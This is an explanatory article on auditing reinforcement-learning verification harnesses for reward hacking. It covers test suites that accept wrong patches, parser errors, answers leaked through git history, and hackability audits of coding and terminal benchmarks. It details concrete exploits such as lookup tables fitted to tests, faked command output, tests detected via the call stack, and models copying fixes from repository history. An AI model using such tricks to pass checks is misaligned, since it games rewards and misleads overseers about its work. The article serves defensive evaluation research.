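# Auditing verification harnesses before scaling reinforcement learning

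## What a verification harness checks and what it is meant to certify

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using a program, the verification function, that decides whether an attempt at a task earns a reward. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a programming task or a longer office job in simulated software. The program then compares the answer with a stored one or runs a set of tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, introduced the name, though the idea of training on checked answers is older. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes instead from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to predict which answers people prefer.

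A verification harness consists of everything that turns an attempt into a reward, including the task environment, the tests or other checker, the answer parser and the scoring code. The verifier is the part that returns pass or fail. An audit checks whether "pass" means what the harness's designers think it means, preferably before a large training run. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, and heard prices of roughly $200 to $2,000 per task. They compared these with an outside estimate of about $2,400 in computing cost per task during training, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy. Their interviewees considered robustness against reward hacking the most important quality. Reward hacking means obtaining reward by satisfying the check without fulfilling the intention behind it.

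### From the prompt to the weight update

One of the simplest harnesses scores answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The Tulu 3 team had the model write out its reasoning, extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the stored answer. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0, except that a response that never reached its end marker scored −10. Even this reward depends on an extractor, a comparison and a rule about endings, and only the comparison relates to arithmetic.

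Tasks for agents, models that act through tools over many steps, need more machinery. An attempt passes through it in this order:

1. The prompt states the job, and the environment supplies the files, tools and simulated applications, often inside a container, a sealed-off package with its own file system.
2. The agent works. The full record of messages, visible reasoning, tool calls, file changes and final output is the trajectory, or rollout.
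3. A parser picks out the thing to judge, such as a number, a block of code or the final state of a database.
4. The verifier compares that thing with a reference or runs tests on it, usually under a time limit. Code-repair tasks use tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, together with tests that passed before and should still pass.
5. The scoring code converts the verdict into a number.
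6. The training algorithm compares the numbers that different attempts earned and adjusts the model's weights.

Most verifiers are output-only checks, meaning they test the final result but not how the agent reached it. This has advantages over taking the agent's word. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building automated evaluations, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A database check can confirm that, but it doesn't show how the reservation got there.

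Some general accounts of RLVR overstate what it can guarantee. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a reward anchored to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", since a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker, though it also concedes that a model will produce solutions that pass and fail to generalise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more careful and acknowledges one failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct. Both are right that RLVR removes the errors of a learned reward model, but the compiler is only one component of the harness. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on programming exercises where the grader will execute a function named `run_tests` even if the response supplied it. Such a response can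 pass without tricking the Python interpreter, which runs the code it receives.

Reward hacking was a known problem well before anyone trained language models this way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a memory error, in its own reward function. To the agent, the error is part of how its environment works, and exploiting it is as valid a way to score as any other. In December of that year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case. The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, and a trained agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, without having to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to rewards for intermediate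 steps, and added that a reward for the final outcome can be hard to specify too. RLVR rewards outcomes, so it inherits this difficulty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recounts that a formal definition of reward hacking followed in 2022, and that by 2025 there was a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so that passing every test requires breaking a rule.

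### Three questions about one attempt

People who build a verification harness would like a pass to certify that the output is correct and that the agent did the task as intended, but a pass shows only that the attempt met the harness's checks. An audit therefore looks for wrong output that passes, correct output that passes although the agent reached it by an unintended route, and correct work that fails.

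For example, an agent might be asked to fix `days_in_month(year, month)`, which returns 28 for every February because its author forgot leap years. Its instructions are to put the corrected function in a code block at the end of its final message. The agent has a command line and a copy of the repository. Three tests determine the reward: April 2023 must give 30, February 2023 must give 28, and February 2024 must give 29. The broken function already passes the first two.

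Four agents attempt the fix. The first makes an honest fix by reading the function and adding the leap-year rule with its exception for century years. The second opens the test file and writes a lookup table that returns 30, 28 and 29 for the three tested dates and 31 for everything else. All tests pass, but the function now wrongly returns 31 days for June. The third lists the repository's history, finds the maintainers' repair for the same bug in a later commit that is still in the container, and pastes in their code. The fourth writes the same repair as the first but quotes the old function earlier in its message for comparison. The parser takes the first code block, so the tests run on the old code and February 2024 fails.

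| Attempt | Did it pass? | Is the output correct? | Was the task done as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | yes | yes | yes |
| Lookup table | yes | no | no |
| Copied fix | yes | yes | no |
| Correct fix, misread by the parser | no | yes | yes |

The lookup table is a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. The misread fix is a false negative, a correct output that the verifier rejects. The copied fix is neither, because its output is the reference solution itself, and no additional test of the output could distinguish it from the honest fix. The lookup table and the copied fix are both unearned passes, as is any pass that an agent forges by interfering with the grader, regardless of its output. More tests would expose the lookup table, but the copied fix has to be prevented by deleting the later commits or detected by reading the trajectory.

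One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model might cheat by checking out future commits if the people who script the repository are not careful. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by examining the git history from previous trials. Graders can also reject a large share of good work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools), the score was 95%. Because the scaffold changed at the same time, the 53-point gain cannot all be attributed to the grader.

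A false negative can also reward the wrong behaviour. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that some of its own tasks were misconfigured. The instructions told agents to optimise up to a stated threshold, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. These tasks were used for evaluation, but in a training run the same grader would have rewarded models for ignoring instructions.

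The word "correct" in the table needs to be defined by a specification. If the prompt had said that the first code block counts as the answer, the misread attempt would have broken a stated rule, and rejecting it would be defensible. Anthropic advises that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, which at least makes such disputes about what the description says.

"As intended" is harder to define. A working programmer who found the fix already in the repository's history would be right to use it, but doing the same in training is nearly worthless because the agent practises finding the answer instead of working it out. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated and a check on the exact sequence of tool calls would penalise them. This advice helps prevent false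 negatives but doesn't help with the copied fix. A workable compromise is probably to leave the route free in general and check only whether the agent accessed the answer or tampered with the grader.

### How the reward becomes an update

Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, at first with a learned reward model; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a verifiable reward fits the same formula. The current model makes *K* attempts at one task, the harness gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ (with *k* = *K* here), and the advantage of attempt *i* is

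$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. When the reward comes only at the end, every token of the attempt receives the same advantage.

Suppose one of eight attempts passes and receives a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.125. The unbiased standard deviation, which divides the summed squared deviations by seven instead of eight, is √0.125, or about 0.354. The normalized value is 0.875 / 0.354, about +2.47, for the passing attempt and −0.125 / 0.354, about −0.35, for each failing attempt. Rewarding a pass with 10 points instead of 1 would give the same normalized values, because the scale cancels.

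This calculation does not depend on how an attempt passed. If the single pass was the copied fix, every token of that trajectory gets +2.47, including the command that listed the history, and seven honest attempts that nearly worked get −0.35 each. The result is worse when the four attempts at the calendar function are treated as their own group. Three pass, so the honest fix, the lookup table and the copied fix each get +0.5. The fourth is a correct fix that the parser misread, so it gets −1.5, and training discourages it three times as strongly as it encourages the lookup table.

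For a group in which *p* of the *K* attempts pass and the others all share one lower reward, the formula of Li and colleagues gives each pass an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-p)}{K\,p}}$$

With eight attempts, that is 2.47 for a lone pass, 1.62 each for two, 0.94 each for four, and zero when all eight pass. An exploit, meaning an attempt that gets an unearned pass, is therefore reinforced most strongly while it is still rare, when someone watching average scores would not notice it. If every attempt in the group passes, that task produces no update, so the reward neither reinforces the exploit further nor trains it away. How much this changes a model in practice has to be measured, and clipping and other details of the algorithm limit the size of any one step.

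### Why a bug keeps paying

A deterministic checker returns the same verdict on the same output every time, so a trick that passes once will keep passing until somebody changes the code, whereas a human grader who lets a sloppy answer through may catch it the next time. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a study of errors in reward checkers, Ray (2026) points out that a model can learn such a trick from repeated reward feedback without reading the code, because training samples outputs, scores them, and then samples the high-scoring kinds more often.

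Thinking of verifier errors as noise is misleading because a model can learn to exploit systematic errors. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers at random and the full reward is 1, every wrong answer receives 0.1 on average, and no kind of wrong answer does better than another. If the same error rate on the original sample comes from one bug, such as a parser that accepts any response containing the right number, wrong answers of that kind always receive the full reward and all others receive nothing. As the model learns to produce answers that exploit the bug, a larger share of its wrong answers pass, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

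Ray tested math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, by replaying 100 generated answers, 60 of them wrong by his rules. Math-verify accepted ten of the 60. All ten were of one type, in which the right value appears in the prose but not in the marked final answer that his rules require, and math-verify accepted every answer of that type. Ray fairly describes this as a mismatch between two conventions for what counts as an answer, but a training run that used math-verify would still reward these answers.

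### Counting the errors

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. In Ray's replay, math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, a false-positive rate of about 17%, and rejected none of the 40 correct outputs, a false-negative rate of 0%.

Before computing either rate, someone has to determine which outputs are wrong, often by running a second, stricter program. Ray says that his strict checkers are a proxy for true correctness and don't prove it, and that a rate of zero means zero on the cases he generated. The rates also depend on the sample. Answers designed to break a checker will produce a higher false-positive rate than a model's ordinary mistakes, and a model may make different mistakes late in training than it did at the start.

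A fix copied from a task's history is a correct output that the verifier accepts, so it counts as neither a false positive nor a false negative. A harness can therefore have no false positives and still reward copying on every task whose history contains the answer.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, which differs from the share of passes that are wrong. In the replay, Math-verify had a false-positive rate of 17%, but ten of the 50 answers it accepted were wrong, or 20%. The two figures are close because 40% of the sample was correct. They can differ widely on hard tasks, which are in short supply for training runs. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees were content with an initial pass rate of 2 or 3 percent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all 20 along with 5% of the wrong ones. It then passes 49 wrong attempts, so 71%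 of the passes are false. If the model later gets 700 in 1,000 right and the verifier's error rate is still 5%, the false share drops to about 2%. The same verifier is therefore most misleading early in training, when a lone pass in a group carries the largest advantage.

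## Output-only checks: measuring how often tests accept wrong solutions

The lookup table for `days_in_month` passed all three tests but gave June 31 days. A fourth test, for June, would catch this error, but adding a line for June to the table would make it pass again. Any set of tests that leaves out some inputs has the same problem. If *f* is correct and no test uses the input *x*, then a function *g* that differs from *f* only at *x* is wrong but passes every test that *f* passes. Passing the tests establishes that a program behaves correctly on the tested inputs. We infer that it behaves correctly on other inputs from how programs are usually produced.

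Passing a test suite is usually good evidence that a program is correct. If a program gives wrong answers on 5% of inputs and a tester draws 50 inputs at random, the program passes with a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. This calculation assumes that the program does not depend on which inputs the tester drew. The assumption roughly holds when the programmer has never seen the tests. It fails when the code was written with the tests in view, or when hundreds of training updates have selected a model for passing one fixed suite, even if the model never saw the tests. Ray therefore warns that a verifier running only visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function.

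How often tests accept wrong solutions is hard to measure, because someone has to decide which of the passing solutions are wrong.

### A list where the puzzle asks for a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) observed language models fitting answers to the tested cases in SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about toy trains that are simple enough to show exactly what went wrong. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. In their smallest example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model can also answer that `train0` is eastbound and `train1` is westbound, which repeats the labels without giving a rule.

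A correct rule can be written in many ways, with its parts in a different order or with other variable names, so comparing its text with a stored rule would reject good answers. Graders therefore often run the answer on the given trains and check the resulting labels, a method known as extensional verification. An answer that only lists each train's label passes this check because every label is right.

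The remedy is to test the same answer again on a renamed copy of the puzzle. A one-to-one mapping Φ gives every train and car a new name (`train0` becomes `t1`, say) and leaves attributes such as "red" and "short" alone. The relations among the objects haven't changed, so the red-car rule still produces the right labels, but the list fails because it refers to a `train0` that no longer exists. Formally, an answer *H* is a shortcut if it covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones on the original puzzle but fails to do so on the renamed copy. The check uses only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial model whose weights and reasoning they cannot see.

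Some of the lists were harder to spot than the one above. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has `car0_1`, or another named car, and so on down to `car10_1`. Someone skimming the answers might mistake this for a rule because it is phrased like one, but each named car only identifies a particular train.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts, and the small GPT-5 nano produced 368. GPT-5 mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. Eight models that the researchers classed as not trained with RLVR produced none, although they failed most of the hard puzzles and so had many opportunities to use shortcuts.

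They conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models, which is somewhat stronger than these counts support. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so the classification of its models as RLVR-trained or not is presumed, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts. The three Olmo models, whose training recipe is public, all had RLVR training, but two produced no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1, had a longer RLVR run than its predecessor and produced 13.

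The training experiment is better evidence. It consisted of two RLVR runs on the puzzles, each starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and lasting about 500 steps. One run used the extensional verifier as the reward, and the other used the renaming verifier. In the extensional run, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per verifier, on one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, but only the verifier differed between the runs.

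The renaming check catches answers fitted to names, which is the kind of fitting these models did, but it can miss other kinds. Any answer that mentions no names gets the same verdict on both copies of a puzzle, so a list that identifies each train by its particular combination of colours and lengths would pass.

### Attacking the tests of 49 repair tasks

Code repair has no ready-made renaming that leaves a correct patch correct and breaks a fitted one. What it does have is a reference solution for each task, usually the fix that the project's maintainers wrote, which the field calls the gold patch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used these to measure how often test suites accept a wrong repair. The main sample came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The audit works as follows:

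1. The attacker, a language model, receives the bug report (the "issue"), the tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the fix it must not write. It proposes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own harness runs every patch to which the attacker gives a confidence of at least 7 out of 10, inside the task's container.
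3. A program compares the changed lines of each passing patch with those of the reference. It ignores white space, then also comments and the difference between `return None` and a bare `return`, and discards any patch that matches.
4. For the patches that remain, another model (Claude Opus 5.5) writes a probe, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks each input as one that the issue states or one that it does not. The probe runs twice on the reference, to weed out inputs whose results vary by themselves, and once on each candidate patch.
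5. A patch whose result differs from the reference's on any remaining input counts as an exploit. A task with at least one confirmed exploit is hackable, and the hackability rate is the share of such tasks.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed the harness, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. Five of the 25 were the same as the reference fix apart from the trivial differences in step 3. Three tasks had no other passing patch, so excluding these five left 20 patches on 11 tasks. Two of the 20 behaved like the reference on every probed input. The other 18 did not, and each of the 11 tasks had at least one of these exploits, so the hackability rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

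Several of the exploits are as crude as the `days_in_month` table. One Django task concerns binary data in a memoryview, Python's wrapper for a block of memory, and the exploit returns the literal bytes `memoryview` whatever the block contains. Another exploit sets the security options for a database connection only when the certificate file has the name used in the test. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy searches the call stack for the names of the two relevant tests and changes the library's behaviour only if it finds one.

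With only 49 tasks, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is wide, from about 13% to 36%. The interval also assumes that the tasks were drawn at random, but Rajan took the first 50 in the dataset's order and dropped one whose reference fix failed in the harness. The remaining 49 all come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

### The same tests against a stronger attacker

Rajan then gave the same prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in three independent runs, and did three more runs without showing the model any of the reference fix. The tasks and tests stayed the same.

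| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 31 to 33 per run | 57.8% (mean of 3 runs) | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 22 to 28 per run | 32.0% (mean of 3 runs) | 10.2% |

The three runs behind the 57.8% found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. These counts are close because each run attacked the same 49 tasks. The Wilson interval for a single run with 28 hackable tasks is still wide, at about 43 to 70%. The runs did not all find the same tasks, and together they found 35 of the 49, or 71%, so the rate depends on how many attempts the auditor allows.

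Which row matters for training is debatable. A model in training doesn't see the reference fix, so the 32.0% is nearer to what a model of that strength would happen to find in a few attempts. The higher figure is a better estimate of how loose the tests are, since they would accept those wrong patches from anyone. An auditor who has the reference fix therefore has good reason to use it to find holes faster.

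These checks are inexpensive. Rajan puts the API calls for three attacker runs and the probes at $14.36, far less than the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for a single task.

### Why a passing exploit may be the right answer

The text comparison in step 3 is needed because attackers often write correct patches even though the prompt asks for wrong ones. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were that fix. When it could see the reference, 6 of 141 were (about 4%). The attacker labelled one of its patches a "minimal true fix". Rajan's explanation is that for a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix. The model may also have memorised some of the answers, as SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024.

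Counting every passing patch would make 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) hackable for Sonnet 4. Version 1 of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, reported that figure, and it is the source of citations of roughly 28.5%. The November 2026 version withdraws it and reports 22.4% instead.

The same thing happens outside code repair. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to cheat on tasks in a computer terminal, then had a language model judge whether each passing attempt had really cheated. Of the passing attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 48% were judged legitimate, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and under 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An audit that counted every passing attempt as a hack would overstate the number of hacks, by an amount that varies widely between models.

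Comparing patches with the reference can also lead the audit to flag good ones. An issue rarely specifies how the code should behave on every input, so a valid patch can differ from the reference, and the probe may find a difference that no user would mind.

This concern applies to some of the exploits Rajan lists. One Django issue is about what should happen when a caller passes an empty list of fields. The reference solution applies the requested behavior to every empty collection, while the supposed exploit applies it only to an empty list. A reviewer might prefer the reference, but the exploit satisfies the issue as written. Rajan read all the passing Sonnet 4 patches and labelled seven of the 18 differing ones "borderline", including this one. Counting only the patches Rajan considered genuine hacks leaves eight hackable tasks and lowers the rate to 16.3%.

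The stricter alternative is to count only differences on inputs that the issue states (last column of the table). That leaves 8.2% for Sonnet 4, and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when it sees part of the reference. This answers most of the objection, but it also excludes real bugs. In another Django task, three patches changed how `escape()` writes an apostrophe, as the issue requested, but didn't update a related function that has to decode it. The reference changed both. The second function wasn't in the issue, but merging any of these patches would have broken it.

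A model marks the inputs, so the marking is also imprecise. Rajan describes an Astropy exploit that changes the result of an example the issue gives as working, but its probe recorded the difference as outside the issue. A difference on a stated input can still be harmless. When model reviewers later examined such differences in the training data of a public coding agent, the first reviewer judged only 60 of 169 to be wrong fixes. That agent was trying to solve the tasks, so the harmless share is probably lower among patches written to cheat.

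The objection changes the estimate considerably but doesn't reduce it to zero. The defensible values are between 8 and 22% for Sonnet 4, and between 22 and 58% for Sonnet 5.5 with the reference in view. No person read any of Sonnet 5.5's 179 differing patches, so the upper end of its range is less certain than the equivalent figure for Sonnet 4.

### Leaderboards cannot vouch for an audit

An audit might be checked without reading patches. If the tests of the flagged tasks are loose, models should pass those tasks more often than other tasks of the same difficulty, and public leaderboards record which tasks each model passed. Rajan tried this with 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Within each human-rated difficulty level, Rajan compared each model's pass rate on flagged tasks with its pass rate on the others, then pooled the differences.

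The result initially appears to support the audit. The models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks Sonnet 5.5 flagged in its first run than on the rest, and 130 of the 134 models passed the flagged tasks more often. Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulties as the flagged ones, and at most one set produced a gap as large.

However, an attacker can hack a task only if it can get some patch through the tests, and some tasks are easier to pass than others for honest and dishonest patches alike. The same attacker had passed 32 tasks with some patch, including all 28 hackable ones. Flagging all 32, whether or not the patches were wrong, gives a gap of 27.1 points. When the random flags also match on whether the attacker could pass the task at all, the 28 hackable tasks no longer stand out clearly (*p* = 0.09). With all three runs pooled, tasks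 hackable in at least two runs do exceed their matched counterparts (*p* = 0.014). Rajan calls this effect real but modest, and 35 of the 39 passable tasks in the pooled data are hackable, which leaves only four for comparison.

The 134 submissions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all faced the same 49 tasks. If the flags happen to fall on easy tasks, nearly all the models will show a positive gap for that reason alone. The version 1 flags included three tasks where the only "exploit" was the reference fix, yet 123 of 134 models still showed a positive gap, averaging 14.1 points. Random flags reached that gap 8% of the time. If loose tests had caused the gap, removing the three mistaken flags should have widened it, but it fell to 7.6 points. Since the correlation looked stronger with known errors included, it cannot show that an audit is free of errors.

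### Training tasks and newer benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is mainly a benchmark, while R2E-Gym is a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Rajan attacked 20 R2E-Gym tasks and got usable results on 16, where the reference solution passed its own tests and at least one attack patch could be applied. The tests accepted an attack on four of the 16. On two of those four, the stated strategy of every passing attack was equivalent to the reference, and Rajan had kept only excerpts of the files, so could no longer probe whether the patches were wrong. Between two and four of the 16 tasks are therefore hackable, but the sample is too small to say whether training sets have looser tests than benchmarks.

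In later attacks on task sets from 2026, Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task once without the tests and once with them in view. Rajan counted a task as hackable only if a passing patch failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Before SWE-bench Pro V2 came out, its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks, but 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled were still hackable. One wrong patch, which was supposed to rewrite database queries, consisted of a table with 16 entries, one for each tested query. Another 35 tasks had a passing patch that the additional tests could not show to be right or wrong, and Rajan left them out of the count. In DeepSWE, nine of 112 tasks were hackable.

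The attacker had fewer attempts on the newer benchmark, and the rule for confirming an exploit was harder to satisfy, so the 57.8% and 23% figures don't show that the newer benchmark's tests are more than twice as strict.

### Blind attacks on terminal tasks

The result of a terminal task, such as configuring a server or recovering a file, is the state of a whole machine, which is harder for an auditor to compare than the patches produced by code repair. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited five collections of terminal tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers. Each attacker received the task instruction and an additional prompt telling it to get past the verifier without doing the task. The attack was blind, meaning the attackers could not read the verifier's source code.

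The attackers obtained 4,848 passes. A language model judged each one and classed 75% as hacks. These hacks came from 323 of a stated 1,968 environments (16%). The researchers checked the first 49 hackable environments by hand and found no false alarms. This supports the count, but the count would miss any hack that the judge mistook for an honest solution.

In one task, the agent must set up a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions. The verifier runs `xrandr`, the command that lists a display's resolutions, and checks that the output includes all three. One attack replaced `xrandr` with a script that prints those three lines. Other attacks installed empty packages with the right names, or started a dummy process whose command line looked like the real display server's. Changing the verifier to block one of these attacks would not block the others.

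Most of the hacks were less inventive. Bercovich and colleagues, who published the attack records as a dataset, sorted the 3,632 hack trajectories into overlapping categories. In the largest category, 2,243 trajectories passed the tests without implementing any real logic, while 1,071 trajectories fabricated the expected output. Fewer read the answers or the verifier's files (529) or replaced system programs and libraries (428). These last two categories reflect failures of access control as much as of testing.

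*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes more examples of the first kind. An agent that had to change the order in which services start added the required directive as a comment, which satisfied a text search but had no effect on the machine. A script for diagnosing disks ignored the diagnostic data and reported disk health from file names such as `healthy_ssd`. Another agent had to clone a disk image but instead made a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. The verifier compared the two byte for byte and found no difference, though there was no independent copy.

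### Three different counts from one audit

The size of this audit depends on which paper one reads. All three report 3,632 hack trajectories from the same three attackers.

| Source | Hackable tasks | Stated total | Share of 1,860 distinct tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 | 1,860 | 17.8% | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 | 1,968 | 17.4% | 13 of 89 |
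| Zeng and colleagues | 409 | 1,860 | 22.0% | 47 of 89 |

The two totals, 1,968 and 1,860, differ because some collections overlap. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20 with it. The larger total counts these 108 tasks twice. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total, so their 16% should be about 17%.

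Zeng and colleagues report 409 hackable tasks. They give the same number of passing attempts as Zhong and colleagues, the same share judged to be hacks, the same manual check and the same 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest of the five collections. The whole difference is in the other four collections, where the count rises from 85 to 171. They give no reason for the change where they describe the audit. A looser standard of confirmation would not obviously explain it, because Bercovich and colleagues had only 395 candidate tasks before they confirmed any. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the lower figures are safer to cite for this audit because a published list of tasks supports them.

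For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figure is either 15% or 53%, depending on the count used. *Terminal-Bench*, the benchmark's paper, describes 89 carefully curated tasks with human-written solutions and comprehensive tests. Merrill and Shaw (2025) wrote in the release announcement that each task had received substantial manual and model-assisted verification. Even by the lower count, this effort left at least one task in seven open to a blind attack. Both figures describe a release that has since been superseded by version 2.1, which revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). However, Rajan found four wrong passes on two of the old tasks and reports that version 2.1 fixed none of them.

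A later experiment suggests that 13 of 89 underestimates how many tasks can be hacked, however one interprets the 47. Zhong and colleagues used 77 tasks from the two Terminal-Bench versions, of which their audit had found 28 (36%) hackable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the audit's attackers, passed 56% of the 77 when given three fresh blind attempts per task. That figure includes some honest solutions because the judge had not yet filtered them out, but the judge later marked only 10% of the passing attempts in this and a related set of attacks as legitimate.

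Zeng and colleagues compare attackers more cleanly, testing each model on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with the same original verifiers. With three blind attempts per task and a judge confirming the hacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.6% and Claude Opus 5 87.3%. When Opus 5 could also read the verifier's source code, it hacked every task.

### What the rate counts

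A hackability rate is the share of tasks for which a specific attacker, with specific information and a fixed number of attempts, produced an output that passed but was classed as wrong under a stated rule. Two rates are comparable only if all of these match, so an auditor who wants to know whether a harness has improved should rerun the same attack on the old and new versions. A rate of zero shows only that this attacker failed under these conditions.

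An audit with few attempts can easily miss an exploit that training is likely to find. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 1% of its attempts at a task. An audit with three attempts will find it about 3% of the time. A group of eight attempts will contain it about 8% of the time, and over 256 independent attempts during training the chance rises to 92%. Training also raises the 1% rate once the exploit first succeeds, because that success gets a large advantage. Using an attacker explicitly instructed to cheat makes up for some of the audit's lack of attempts, since it looks for exploits while an ordinary model would mostly try to do the task.

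The rate is also a share of tasks, whereas the false-positive rate defined earlier is a share of wrong outputs. A task counts as hackable after one exploit, even if its tests reject every ordinary mistake. Rajan's work on DeepSWE shows that the two kinds of number can differ widely. The attacks hacked 8% of the tasks, but model reviewers confirmed only 12 wrong patches, or 0.9%, among 1,344 passing patches from the five best models with downloadable patches. Those models had not been told to cheat, and the review was strict enough that 0.9% is a lower bound. Rajan had excluded the tasks already fixed after the attacks, so the 12 wrong patches presumably came from tasks that the attacks had missed.

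The rate does not count correct solutions that the tests reject. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. The rate also leaves out copied fixes, because Rajan's text comparison would match them to the reference and discard them as false alarms.

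## Leaked answers and graders the agent can reach

An agent that copies the reference fix submits correct code, so better tests won't catch it. If an agent can change the test results, it can pass without correct code. An auditor can look for both problems by checking whether the environment gives the agent access to the answer or the scoring, without first producing a wrong solution and proving it wrong.

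### How answers come within reach

The simplest leak is a file that contains the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on mixed tasks, describes a model that had to write a missing piece of a program and instead copied a finished version from a leftover build directory. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model of that name, builders who compile a project with the reference patch applied can unintentionally leave behind logs, binaries and cached bytecode that reveal the fix.

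Some harnesses reveal the answer in their own messages. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another training report, counts 60 environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, usually in feedback text, tool-result metadata, or an error message meant to help the agent retry. In SWE-rebench V2, a collection of repair tasks, the harness returned the name and status of each hidden test after every failed submission.

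Version history is harder to clean because git, the system most software projects use to record changes, rarely deletes anything. Each saved state is a commit, and branches and tags are named pointers to commits. Builders of a repair task usually clone the whole project and set it back to the base commit, the state before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that moving or deleting a pointer doesn't remove any commits. The later commits stay in git's store until a clean-up removes them. By default, the clean-up keeps recent commits and any still listed in the reflog, git's record of where its pointers used to be. A builder can therefore delete every later branch, see no later commits in the usual history listing, and still ship the fix with the task.

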